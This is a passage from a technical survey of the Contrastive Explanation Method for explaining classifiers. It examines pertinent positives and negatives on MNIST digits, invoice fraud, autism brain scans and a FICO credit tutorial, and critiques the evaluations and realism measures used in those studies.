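Besides the bar that turns a 3 into a 5, Dhurandhar and colleagues show a horizontal line that closes the open top of a 4 and turns it into a 9. They also show a 7 that becomes a 9, a 6 that becomes a 4, a 1 that gains a loop and becomes a 6, and a 0 that becomes an 8. In Alibi's example, a smaller network with a test accuracy of 98.7 per cent gives an image a 99.96 per cent probability of being a 5. The PN turns it into a 3, and the network still classifies the PP as a 5.

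Dhurandhar and colleagues ran the search with and without the autoencoder term. The PP for a 2 was a small part of the digit's tail without the term, but had a thicker tail and more of the vertical curve with it. The term also made the line that closes the 4 much more pronounced. For the 0, it led the search to add pixels to the bottom loop, so the two holes of the resulting 8 were closer in size.

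The thicker strokes are easier to read, but they fit the definition of a PP less well. A PP is supposed to be minimal, and the PPs found with the autoencoder contain all the pixels highlighted without it, plus others. The small piece of tail was already enough for the network to output 2, so a reader who sees only the thicker version will think the network needs more of the digit than it does. The extra pixels added to the 0 were also unnecessary, since the network had already switched to 8 before the holes matched. In both cases the extra pixels come from the autoencoder's training.

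### The same images under LIME and relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation marked most pixels as neutral, including the black background. The pixels it marked as positive mostly agreed with the PPs, although the PPs covered more of each digit. It found little negative relevance. The exceptions included a small curve at the upper left of the 4, which the PP also left out, and part of the 3 that, according to Dhurandhar and colleagues, one would have to delete to see a clear 3.

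LIME marked nearly the whole digit as relevant in most images. A thin white digit on black does not divide into many useful patches, so the coarse result is due as much to the choice of patches as to LIME.

Neither method produced anything like the bar above the 3 or the line across the 4, which is the best argument for PNs in the digit experiment. The comparison of PPs with relevance maps is weaker because Dhurandhar and colleagues compared only a few images by eye and did not ask readers which explanation helped them predict what the network would do.

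### A test that the search had already applied

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the explanations by giving the classifier each PP by itself and each original image with its PN added. Every PP kept the original class and every PN changed it, on the digits and on their two other datasets. They conclude that users can trust the method to produce informative explanations.

The search almost guarantees this result, because it returns only perturbations that met the class condition on the same classifier used for the check. A returned PN that did not change the class would point to a rounding error or a bug. The check can show only that the solver found a solution for every image tested, and Dhurandhar and colleagues do not say how many digit images they used.

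CEM had a lower success rate in a later test by Kenny and Keane (2020), reported in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*. They used Alibi's version of CEM to look for PNs for 163 MNIST images and found none for 25 of them (15 per cent). They had chosen hard images, 41 of which their network misclassified and another 62 of which it classified correctly with a probability below 0.8. Some of the failures may also come from Alibi's software, which applies too strong a soft threshold and works with probabilities instead of logits.

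### Explanation or attack

Attacks on image classifiers succeed because a network's output can change in response to patterns that people do not notice or cannot interpret. CEM is adapted from these attacks, so a PN might be such a pattern. The rule that a PN may only add to the image does not prevent this, because scattered faint grey specks are also additions.

Researchers who work on counterfactual images still treat this as a basic problem. *CounterFlow* (2026) notes that the usual objective, finding the closest input that the classifier puts in another class, produces an adversarial example. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that such an image can meet the formal requirements of an explanation, because it changes the class and is close to the original, without showing which features would have to be different.

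CEM's penalty on absolute changes and its autoencoder term make such specks less likely, but neither requires the new image to look like the new class. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits can rebuild a 5 with a small blemish quite well, because the image is still a typical 5.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) criticises CEM for using plain features instead of concepts that people recognise. On the digits, the method outputs a list of pixel changes. A human reader has to recognise a "horizontal line" in them, and would have nothing to name if the pixels were scattered.

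### Guiding the search with prototypes

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show how the autoencoder term can fail. They used CEM's PN objective but allowed the search to remove ink as well as add it. Given a 5, the search produced an image that still looked like a 5 but that the network classified as a 3. The autoencoder reconstructed this image as a clear 5.

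Their remedy is to pull the search towards typical examples of another class. The encoder, the half of the autoencoder that compresses, turns each image into a short code. For each class $i$, they take the $K$ training images that the classifier assigns to $i$ and whose codes are closest to that of the input, and average their codes to get a prototype:

$$\mathrm{proto}_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{ENC}(x_k^i).$$

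They then pick the class $j$, other than the original, whose prototype is nearest to the input's code, and add the term

$$\theta\,\|\mathrm{ENC}(x_0+\delta)-\mathrm{proto}_j\|_2^2$$

to the objective, where $\theta$ is its weight. For the digits, $K$ was 5. With the new term, the search turned the 5 into a recognisable 6 instead of a doubtful 3. The foil had changed too, because the encoder now chose it. The encoder is a separate network from the one whose decision needs explaining.

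To measure the improvement, Van Looveren and Klaise introduced the IM1 score. They trained one autoencoder on only the new class and another on only the original class. IM1 is the first autoencoder's reconstruction error on an image divided by the second's, so a value below 1 means the image looks more like the new class. They tested six versions of the objective, all of which included the penalties for size, on 50 images of each digit with three random seeds per image.

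| Other terms in the objective | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 13.1 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Class, autoencoder | 8.4 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Class, prototype | 3.1 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Class, autoencoder, prototype | 2.3 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.9 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.0 | 1,116 | 1.19 |

The second row is the closest to CEM. Adding the prototype term to it cut the search time by almost three quarters and improved IM1, but made larger changes to the image. Adding the autoencoder term as well made IM1 slightly worse. The prototype term can also replace the class term, which helps when a user can only query the model. Estimating the gradient of the class term for a 28-by-28 image takes 1,568 predictions per step, while a search guided only by prototypes needs one.

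However, the average IM1 stayed above 1 in all six versions. By this measure, even the best version produced images that still resembled the original digit slightly more than the new one.

### Later measurements of realism

Kenny and Keane compared CEM's PNs with counterfactuals from four other methods, including the prototype method and one of their own, PIECE. PIECE finds features inside the classifier that would be unusual in the new class, changes them to the values expected there, and uses a generative network trained on digits to draw the result. Min-Edit, another of the four, uses the same generative network but stops as soon as the class changes.

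They used four measures of realism. The first is IM1. The second is the average score over 1,000 runs with parts of the classifier randomly switched off, since an image unlike the training data tends to get unstable scores. The third is the distance to the nearest training image, measured inside the classifier. For the fourth, substitutability, they trained a simple classifier on the generated images and tested it on real digits. A score of 50 means that it was half as accurate as when trained on the real training set.

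| Method | Average score (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Substitutability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 43.9 |
| Prototype-guided | 0.53 | 1.02 | 1.28 | 34.8 |
| Min-Edit | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 42.9 |
| PIECE | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 69.3 |

PIECE did best on every measure by a wide margin. Part of that margin comes from the choice of measures, because the distance measure compares the same internal classifier features that PIECE sets to typical values. This objection applies less to substitutability, because the simple classifier works directly on pixels. The generative network alone does not explain the difference either, since Min-Edit also used it and scored about the same as CEM on substitutability.

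CEM also beat the prototype method on all four measures. One of these was IM1, which Van Looveren and Klaise had designed and on which their method had done better. The two experiments used different networks and images, and only Kenny and Keane tested CEM with its additions-only rule. Even so, the advantage of prototypes on digits seems less certain than it did after the first experiment.

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, give further reason for doubt. They did not test CEM, but they did test the prototype method, a plain gradient search that penalises absolute changes, and a method based on a generative network. Their "oracle score" is the percentage of counterfactuals that a second, separately trained classifier assigns to the same new class. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network should usually fail to convince another.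 The generative method scored 93 per cent on MNIST, the plain search 73 per cent and the prototype method only 38 per cent. (They ran the prototype method with Alibi's default settings, which may not suit digits.)

The oracle score depends heavily on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels and trained new classifiers to match, the plain search's score for the same images fell from 73 to 48 per cent. The score is still a more demanding test than the original check of CEM, in which the classifier that guided the search also evaluated the result.

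Measures of the size of a change can be misleading. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a 7 with two counterfactuals that their network classifies as 9. One still looks like a 7 and the other looks like a 9. The one that still looks like a 7 scores about ten times better on a measure that combines absolute and squared changes, much as CEM's elastic net does.

### Decisions from a few pixels

The corresponding worry about PPs is that a handful of pixels may be enough for the network to identify a digit that no person would recognise from them. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) studied this on MNIST with "sufficient input subsets", which are closely related to PPs. A subset is sufficient if the network still gives the class a probability of at least 0.7 when every pixel outside the subset takes its average value.

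To find one, they remove pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the probability least. They then put pixels back, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches 0.7 again. A pixel in such a subset keeps its full brightness, whereas CEM can dim it. The procedure guarantees that dropping any single pixel from the result would bring the probability below 0.7, while CEM's search may stop at a PP that is larger than necessary.

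Carter and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a similarly accurate but simpler network without filters, using images that both confidently classified as 4. The convolutional network relied mainly on short connected strokes that made up a small part of the digit. In one group of images, a pair of parallel slanted lines was enough. The simpler network relied on pixels spread over the whole digit. Sets of pixels that were sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. Carter and colleagues infer that the convolutional network is more likely to mistake other handwritten characters for a 4 if they share a few of its strokes.

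The small piece of tail that was the PP for a 2 is probably not an artifact of CEM's search, because a different procedure on a different network also showed that convolutional classifiers can identify a digit from a fragment. On MNIST, the fragments are at least pieces of pen stroke, and a person who knows the original digit can see where they belong.

With colour photographs, the fragments can be meaningless to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds. They kept the 5 per cent of pixels most important to a network's classification and blanked out the rest. One network classified 94.8 per cent of these fragments correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of the full photographs. With a random 5 per cent of pixels, its accuracy fell to 10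 per cent, the same as guessing. Four people classified fragments of 100 photographs and got 19.2 per cent right on average, whereas people classify about 94 per cent of full photographs correctly.

New networks trained only on the remnants of the training photographs did almost as well on the remnants of the test photographs, with 95.0 per cent correct for the same type of network. Carter and colleagues conclude that the patterns are real regularities in the dataset, and that the first networks were not merely overconfident about meaningless input. Part of the effect might come from the selection itself, because the pixels were chosen to support the first network's prediction, so their positions may reveal the class. In either case, a method that looks for the smallest sufficient part of a photograph can easily select pixels that mean nothing to a person.

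### Odd explanations of odd models

However, if a network decides on the basis of a few scattered pixels, an accurate explanation should show those pixels. Carter and colleagues argue that methods favouring explanations that look sensible to people may mislead users into thinking a model works as intended. On this view, a messy PN is useful evidence about the classifier, and an autoencoder or prototype that tidies it up may hide a fault.

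In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network on MNIST to over 90 per cent accuracy and used three methods to turn one image of a 9 into a 7. The first looked for the smallest change and produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The second produced what looked like an adversarial example. The third searched with the help of a generative model and produced a plausible 7. The network gave all three images a very high probability of being a 7.

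The example only partly supports the reply. All three images accurately show how the network behaves, so changing the class is not enough to make one of them *the* explanation. Altmeyer and colleagues propose that a counterfactual is faithful if it resembles what the network has learned about the new class. To find this out, they start from random images and repeatedly adjust them to raise the network's score for a 7, adding a little random noise at each step. They then measure how far the counterfactual is from the resulting images. If these images look like static, a faithful counterfactual will too.

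By this standard, an odd PN from CEM could arise because the classifier responds to the odd pattern in general, or because the search stopped at one of many small changes that happen to cross the boundary. The reply justifies the PN only in the first case. Running CEM with and without the autoencoder helps separate the classifier's contribution from the autoencoder's, as the tail of the 2 shows, but it does not reveal whether a different starting point would have led to a different PN.

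How odd an explanation can acceptably look also depends on the reader. An engineer looking for faults wants to know that a few grey specks change the network's classification from 4 to 9. Someone who asks why the image is not a 9 learns little from the specks, even if they describe the network accurately.

Recent work is divided in the same way. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses an attack to make explanations on MNIST and other data, but the attack changes only the internal code of a generative model, so that the results look like real images. *CounterFlow* also uses a generative model to make its explanations plausible. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that generative methods can produce explanations that do not match how the classifier decides.

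*Counterfactual Training* (2026) changes the classifier instead of the explanation. It uses counterfactuals during training, with MNIST as one of the datasets, so that counterfactuals faithful to the classifier also become plausible. It compares three ways to generate the training counterfactuals, and the one that Altmeyer and colleagues had designed for faithfulness generally made the trained model's counterfactuals most realistic. Counterfactuals that depend on a separate generative model are less suitable for training because much of their content comes from that model, so the classifier cannot learn much from them.

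## Invoices and brain scans judged by experts

Dhurandhar and colleagues relied on specialists for their other two tests of CEM, because judging whether an invoice looks fraudulent, or which connections in a brain scan point to autism, takes more training than reading a digit.

### Three invoices

The fraud data covered one year of a large corporation's purchasing, with millions of invoices from tens of thousands of vendors in 150 countries. The team that approves the invoices had labelled them as low, medium or high risk, using the invoices and sources such as lists of tax havens and suspect businesses. A similar tool was already in use, and Dhurandhar, Ravi and colleagues (2015), in *Robust System for Identifying Procurement Fraud*, reported that in six months it had found over 80 per cent more true positives than its users' previous tools.

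For the 2018 test, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a three-layer network on tens of features, many of which recorded whether a particular event applied to an invoice. The network predicted the risk level with 91.6 per cent accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the rest. The company's experts wanted to know the reasons for the network's decisions before trusting it.

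Yes-or-no events suit PPs and PNs better than most data do, because adding an event can mean only one thing. Dhurandhar and colleagues left out the autoencoder because they considered every combination of events possible. They give one example from each risk level:

| Risk | Events that apply | PP | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High spending with this vendor; vendor registered with the company; vendor has a DUNS number | Registered; DUNS number | High-risk country |
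| Medium | Registered; risky commodity; high-risk country | Registered; risky commodity | Vendor on a list of forbidden parties |
| High | High spending; risky commodity; low financial maturity; only a PO box | High spending; risky commodity; only a PO box | Registered; DUNS number |

For the low-risk invoice, the registration and the DUNS number (an identifier that Dun & Bradstreet issues to businesses) are enough for the network to output "low", but moving the vendor to a high-risk country would change the output. The expert agreed that the two events make the invoice low risk, and added that a high-risk country would raise the risk "given that the invoice amount is already high".

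That remark depends on the high spending, which appears in neither list. The PP omits it because it counts against low risk, and the PN omits it because it is already present. If the network combines events as the expert does, the country changes the risk level only because spending is high, but the explanation does not show this.

Whether a fact appears in the PP or the PN also depends on how someone worded the event. The high-risk vendor is not registered, so registration is part of the PN. If the database had recorded "not registered" as an event, the same fact could have appeared only in the PP. The event "only a PO box" is already worded this way, since it records the lack of a street address as something present.

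The three PPs cannot all be minimal. The network assigns a risk level even to a blank invoice, one with every feature at zero, so for any invoice at that level the smallest sufficient part is empty. The three examples cover every risk level, so one of them must share the blank invoice's level, yet each has a PP with at least two events. A positive margin could explain this, but Dhurandhar and colleagues appear to have used a margin of zero.

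### What the acceptance rates measure

Dhurandhar and colleagues randomly chose 15 invoices from each risk level and asked experts whether the highlighted features were suitable to produce the classification. The experts accepted 90.3 per cent of the PPs and 94.7 per cent of the PNs, compared with 86.6 per cent of LIME's explanations and 88.2 per cent of those from layer-wise relevance propagation.

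CEM's lead over LIME is 3.7 percentage points, or 1.7 invoices out of 45, and its lead over relevance propagation is less than one invoice. If the experts preferred CEM to LIME on two invoices and never preferred LIME, chance could explain the result, because two such invoices would both favour the same method half the time even if the methods were equally good. The acceptance rate is also uncertain, since 41 acceptances out of 45 would be compatible with a true rate from about 79 to 96 per cent.

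It is unclear what Dhurandhar and colleagues counted. The figure of 90.3 per cent cannot be a share of 45 invoices, because 40 acceptances would be 88.9 per cent and 41 would be 91.1 per cent. The paper does not give the number of experts, but no panel of up to ten, with each expert giving a yes or no on every invoice, could produce all four published percentages. The experts may have judged events one by one, or each may have seen only some of the invoices.

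The comparison was also uneven, because neither LIME nor relevance propagation is designed to find a sufficient set of features. Dhurandhar and colleagues substituted the features that each method scored as positively relevant for a PP. They offered no substitute for PNs, so neither method has a result to compare with the 94.7 per cent.

In comments published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer remarked that the experts seemed to like everything they were shown. The reviewer also doubted that the differences were statistically significant and asked whether the experts were good at judging risk. The test did not include a set of randomly chosen events, which would have shown how readily the experts accepted any plausible list.

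An expert's approval depends on the network as well as the explanation. The network learned from the labels of people who approve invoices, so an accurate explanation of a well-trained network should look familiar to an expert in the same field. As with the digits, an accurate explanation of a faulty network may look odd, and an expert might reject it for that reason.

Approval also doesn't show that an explanation helps anyone do their job. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations helped three professional fraud analysts review online purchases, with 500 purchases in each condition. They tested LIME and two other methods that score features, but not CEM. As controls, they used explanations made of random features and explanations made of irrelevant ones,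 such as the seconds in a transaction's timestamp.

The analysts' mistakes cost 8.9 per cent of the attainable revenue when they saw only the model's risk score. The loss was between 9.7 and 11.6 per cent with the three real explanation methods, 9.0 per cent with random features and 9.7 per cent with irrelevant ones. None of the real methods differed significantly from the score alone, though together they made the analysts slower. The analysts rated the information as high quality 68 per cent of the time with LIME and 54 per cent of the time with only the score. They could recognise poor explanations, rating the random and irrelevant ones much lower, but the real explanations did not improve their decisions.

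The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy. In that experiment half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with a realistic 15 per cent in the later one, and every mistake counted equally, whatever it cost. With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not assign different people to different conditions. All three saw the conditions in the same order, so they may have become better at ignoring explanations over time.

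Small or poorly described panels are common in this field. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with some kind of human study. Thirteen of these did not report the number of participants, several relied on two or three domain experts, and many did not disclose how the participants were connected to the authors. The number of human studies is probably higher, because the search required particular phrases in the title or abstract. It would have missed the CEM paper, for example, although Dhurandhar and colleagues did more than most in the field by asking experts at all.

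### Brain scans and autism

The second expert test used resting-state functional MRI scans, which record brain activity while a person lies still, from a public collection called the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE). Researchers call two brain regions functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together. Dhurandhar and colleagues divided each brain into 200 regions and calculated the correlation for every pair, using only the positive values. This gave 19,900 possible connections per person for only 293 people, 147 autistic and 146 typical. All were right-handed males, with an average age of 16.5.

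A single-layer network classified 61.17 per cent of them correctly when tested on each person in turn after training on all the others. That is about 179 people, compared with 147 if it had always answered "autistic". Dhurandhar and colleagues say this accuracy matched the best results on the dataset at the time. Other studies have reported much higher accuracies on different subsets of ABIDE, including 77 and 86 per cent in two that *ASD-SAENet* mentions. The review *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* found accuracies from 50 to 94 per cent for autism, but the subsets ranged from 110 to 1,054 people, so the figures are hard to compare.

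Dhurandhar and colleagues then examined ten randomly chosen people, five of whom the classifier had labeled autistic and five typical. They grouped the connections in each PP and PN by seven large brain networks. In four of the five people classified as autistic, the PPs mostly involved the visual network. In all five, the PNs mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions active when the mind is at rest. The pattern was reversed in the people classified as typical.

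Relevance propagation also highlighted the default mode network in all five people classified as typical, but the visual network in only two of the five classified as autistic. Dhurandhar and colleagues concluded that CEM was better, because earlier studies had found too much connectivity in the visual network of autistic people and too little in the default mode network. The difference between the methods amounts to two people. Agreement with what is known about autism is also a poor test of whether an explanation describes this particular classifier. The same NIPS reviewer complained that the paper offered little about the experts' part in the evaluation beyond the phrase "With the help of domain experts".

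The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears. If "single-layer" means that the connections feed directly into the class scores, the classifier is linear, and each connection always pushes towards the same class. A PP for "autistic" can then contain only connections that push towards "autistic", and a PN for "typical" must add connections from the same group. So if the visual network dominates the PPs of one class, it is likely to appear in the PNs of the other, whatever role it actually plays in autism.

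### Faithful to the classifier, uninformative about autism

Even if CEM describes the classifier perfectly, the classifier is wrong about nearly two people in five. Dhurandhar and colleagues do not report how many of their ten subjects it classified correctly. If it classifies a typical person as autistic, a faithful PP lists the connections that led to the mistake, and anyone who took those connections for signs of autism would repeat the error.

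The agreement with earlier studies suggests that the classifier picked up a real difference, but the evidence that the difference is real comes from those studies. A researcher can find out whether autistic people have weaker connections in the default mode network by comparing the two groups without a classifier.

A more accurate classifier would not remove the problem entirely. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give an example with two measurements. Let $z$ be a person's true class, either 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with the class:

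$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta .$$

The score $x_1-x_2$ equals $z$, so a classifier that uses it is always right. Yet $x_2$ alone contains no information about the class. It is useful only because subtracting it removes the disturbance from $x_1$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

A person with $z=1$ and $\eta=0.5$ has measurements $(1.5,\,0.5)$. With zero as the base value, the search for a PN has to raise $x_2$, because raising $x_1$ would make class 1 more certain. Increasing $x_2$ by 1 brings the score down to the boundary, so the explanation is that the person is in class 1 because $x_2$ is not higher. This explanation is entirely faithful to a perfect classifier, even though people in class 1 do not have lower values of $x_2$ than anyone else.

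Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe how this could happen in medicine. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model would use age to correct for this, and an explanation might then list age as a reason for the diagnosis. They show that several popular methods, including relevance propagation and counterfactual explanations, give weight to suppressor variables such as age. A PN is a special case of a counterfactual explanation, so a connection in the default mode network could appear in a PN for the same reason, even if it does not differ between autistic and typical people.

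Using the missing connections as a target for therapy would be even riskier. Adding them changes the classifier's output, but Haufe and colleagues point out that a change to an input can alter a model's prediction without altering the condition itself. For instance, treating a symptom of a genetic condition may change the prediction but not the condition.

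## A home-equity credit application

For credit decisions, IBM has published a complete worked example with the data, the trained network and the log of the search, whereas nobody outside the company can rerun the invoice test because its data are private. The credit example is a tutorial in AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that IBM Research released in August 2019. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, explain that the toolkit contains ten methods because different people need different explanations. In the tutorial, a data scientist gets readable rules, a loan officer gets similar past applicants, and the bank's customer gets a PN or a PP from CEM.

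### The data and the network

FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, released the data for a competition in 2018. The data describe 10,459 anonymous homeowners who applied for a home-equity line of credit (HELOC), which lets people borrow against the part of their home's value that they own outright. Researchers still test explanation methods on these data, for example in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026).

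Each applicant has 23 features from a credit report. One is the external risk estimate, a score that combines several markers of risk; higher values mean lower risk. Another is the revolving debt burden, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts as a percentage of the credit limit. The target is repayment, which FICO labelled "Bad" for the 5,459 applicants who fell at least 90 days behind in the 24 months after the account opened and "Good" for the other 5,000.

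The tutorial treats a prediction of "Good" as approval and "Bad" as refusal. This is a simplification, because FICO could only know how people repaid if they had received the credit, so the "refused" applicant below probably received it.

Before training, the tutorial rescales every feature so that its lowest value in the data becomes −0.5 and its highest becomes 0.5. The network has 262 adjustable weights and passes the 23 features through ten hidden units to produce two scores, one per class. It classifies 72.2 per cent of the test applicants correctly, compared with about 52 per cent for always answering "Bad".

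### Applicant 1272, refused

The table shows the main features of the tutorial's two applicants, next to the profiles that CEM produced for them.

| Feature | 1272 | 1272 with PN | 9 | PP of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 65 | 80.84 | 74 | 74 |
| Average months on file | 52 | 65.62 | 65 | 4 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 21.4 | 61 | 61 |
| Total accounts | 19 | 19 | 65 | 0 |
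| Accounts never delinquent (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Worst delinquency in last 12 months (0 to 7, 7 is best) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Revolving debt burden (%) | 57 | 57 | 12 | 0 |
| Instalment debt burden (%) | 79 | 79 | 80 | 0 |
| Network's prediction | Bad | Good | Good | Good |

The network gives applicant 1272 a score of 0.41 for "Bad" and −0.39 for "Good", or a probability of about 69 per cent for "Bad". The PN raises three features and leaves the other 20 unchanged. According to the tutorial, the bank would have accepted the application with a risk score of 81, about 66 months on file and a little over 21 satisfactory accounts.

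The tutorial's summary describes the months on file as the time that the loan application was on file, but its section for data scientists describes the same feature as the average age of the applicant's credit history. A customer who read only the summary might think that the application had to stay on file for another year.

The three increases are also larger than needed to change the decision, so the printed figures are not thresholds the applicant must reach. With the PN, "Good" leads by 0.41, about twice the margin κ of 0.2. If the scores change linearly between the two profiles, two thirds of each increase would make the two classes' scores equal, at a risk score of about 75.5, 61 months on file and 20 satisfactory accounts.

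### What the log shows

According to the log, the search for this PN tried nine values of $c$, the weight of the class term, in this order: 10, 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125, 2.81, 2.66, 2.73 and 2.77. The search lowers $c$ after a success and raises it after a failure, so it must have failed at 2.5, 2.66 and 2.73 and succeeded at the values of 2.81 or more. At 2.5, the perturbation had shrunk to exactly zero halfway through the run.

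For each search, the log shows the state after the first step and again 500 steps later. With $c=3.75$, the absolute changes at the later step sum to 0.1749 and their squares sum to 0.0306. Since 0.0306 is the square of 0.1749, only one feature can have changed. It is most likely the risk score, raised by about 16 points. "Good" already leads by 0.135 at this step, so the change would have counted as a PN with a margin of zero. Because the search required a margin of 0.2, the applicant received three reasons instead of one.

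The tutorial describes κ as a gap between class probabilities, but its network outputs logits. A lead of 0.2 in logits corresponds to class probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, so κ requires much less confidence than the description suggests.

The first steps also show that the toolkit uses the soft threshold printed in the 2018 paper, which is too strong. After one step, the sum of absolute changes is 0.0335 with $c=2.5$ and 0.0502 with $c=2.8125$. A straight line through these points reaches −0.1 at $c=0$, as expected if the software subtracts the whole of $\beta=0.1$ instead of the standard 0.001.

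### Applicant 9, approved

For the approved applicant, the tutorial computes a PP with $\beta$ raised to 10. The PP keeps the risk score of 74, the 61 satisfactory accounts and the record of never being delinquent. It also has four months on file and a value of 2 for the worst delinquency ever, which is the lowest value of that feature in the data, according to the tutorial.

It presents the four months as a fourth part of the PP, a feature that CEM reduced but did not remove. Four months is almost certainly also the lowest value in the data. In one line of the log, a feature adds 0.161 to the sum of absolute changes, which matches an average of 65 months on a scale from 4 to 383. If four months is the lowest value, the PP consists of three features at their full original values, with every other feature at its base value.

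The all-or-nothing result follows from the settings. Every feature spans one unit after rescaling, but the soft threshold subtracts 10, so a feature changes only if the gradient step moves it more than ten units. It then nearly always overshoots its original value, and the projection returns it to exactly that value. The PP in the three-feature example kept about a fifth of one feature, but this search can rarely keep only part of a feature.

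The perturbation is zero in both printed log lines when $c$ is 10 and when it is 100. The search first succeeded at 1,000, then failed at 550, 775 and 887.5 before succeeding again at 943.75. For the PP it returned, the original class leads by 0.69, more than three times the margin.

### Profiles that nobody could have

With the pertinent negative applied, applicant 1272 has 21.4 satisfactory accounts but only 19 accounts in total. The pertinent positive for applicant 9 has 61 satisfactory accounts but a total of zero. It also combines a record of never having been delinquent with the worst code for delinquency in the last 12 months.

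Nothing in the objective prevents this. The tutorial sets the weight of the autoencoder term to 100 but supplies no autoencoder, so the term stays at zero throughout the log. CEM treats the number of satisfactory accounts and the total number of accounts as separate quantities, although the total includes the satisfactory accounts.

The account ages cause a less obvious conflict. Suppose the average months on file covers all 19 accounts, and the applicant opens four new ones today. The average falls from 52 months to 43, and then takes almost two years to reach 65.62. By then the oldest account would be about 279 months old, but the PN leaves its age at 256 months.

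A rule that satisfactory accounts cannot exceed total accounts would exclude both impossible totals. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) uses such rules for house prices, including one that forbids a home in Manhattan with more than four bedrooms. On the FICO data, someone would first have to examine the records, because one real applicant in the tutorial's training data has 61 satisfactory accounts and a total of 37. Either FICO counts the two differently from what their names suggest, or the record is wrong.

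An impossible profile is less of a problem for a PP than for a PN. A PP is a test input that shows what the network's decision requires, and no customer has to attain its profile. The tutorial, however, offers the PN as an answer to customers who want to know which changes would qualify them for credit.

### A blank profile that is far from blank

The tutorial sets each feature's base value to the lowest value in the data. That value is favourable for debt but the worst possible for the risk score and the delinquency codes. A "blank" applicant therefore has no debt and no recent credit enquiries, but has a risk score of 0 and a very poor payment record.

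In applicant 9's PP, lowering the revolving burden from 12 per cent to 0 and the instalment burden from 80 per cent to 0 probably helped the applicant, although the tutorial says that the zeros mark features that were not important. The three remaining features are enough for approval in someone with no debts, but the explanation does not show that they would be enough with applicant 9's actual debts.

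A zero can also mislead when it stands for missing information. FICO uses the code −7 for the months since the last delinquency when an applicant has never had one, and the tutorial's processing appears to turn this code into 0. The network receives the same value for applicant 1272, who has never missed a payment, as for someone who missed one this month.

In the PP searches that never moved, the log records scores of −2.32 for "Good" and 2.13 for "Bad", a probability of about 99 per cent for "Bad". The settings suggest that these scores belong to the blank profile, in which every feature has its lowest value. If so, the network classifies the blank profile as "Bad", and every refused applicant's PP could be empty, as with the blank invoice. This is an inference from the log, since the tutorial computes no PP for a refused applicant.

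An empty pertinent positive would not help the people who most need an explanation. MACEM can use medians as base values, which would change what the blank profile means.

### The debt that neither list can mention

Applicant 1272 uses 57 per cent of the available revolving credit. FICO's data dictionary lists this burden among the features that raise risk as they increase, and reducing it by paying down a credit card is one of the few things a refused applicant could start immediately. The PN cannot include the burden, because a PN could only raise it. If the PP is empty, it cannot include the burden either.

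The same applies to five other features that FICO expects to increase risk, including the number of recent credit enquiries and the number of cards near their limit. A refused applicant would benefit from lower values of all six. If the network has learned the relationships that FICO expects, none of the six can ever appear in a CEM explanation as a reason for a refusal.

As with the invoices, the definition of the feature matters. If FICO had recorded the unused share of the credit limit, a pertinent negative could have raised it from 43 per cent.

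The restriction also confuses experts. The Alan Turing Institute's online guide *Contrastive Explanation Method* describes a refused applicant who would have succeeded without some recent late payments, and calls those payments a pertinent negative. The guide reverses the terms, since the payments are present, but its example gives the explanation a refused applicant would want.

### What an applicant can change

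Researchers call a feature actionable if the person concerned can change it. The largest change in the PN is a 16-point increase in the external risk estimate, which other organisations calculate from the applicant's history. An applicant can raise this estimate only indirectly, and the 16-point target doesn't show which behaviour to change.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), a study of whether people who have been refused can do anything to reverse the decision, treats the risk estimate, past delinquencies and the length of the account history in the FICO data as impossible to change. It allows the average time on file to change, while *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) allows it only to rise.

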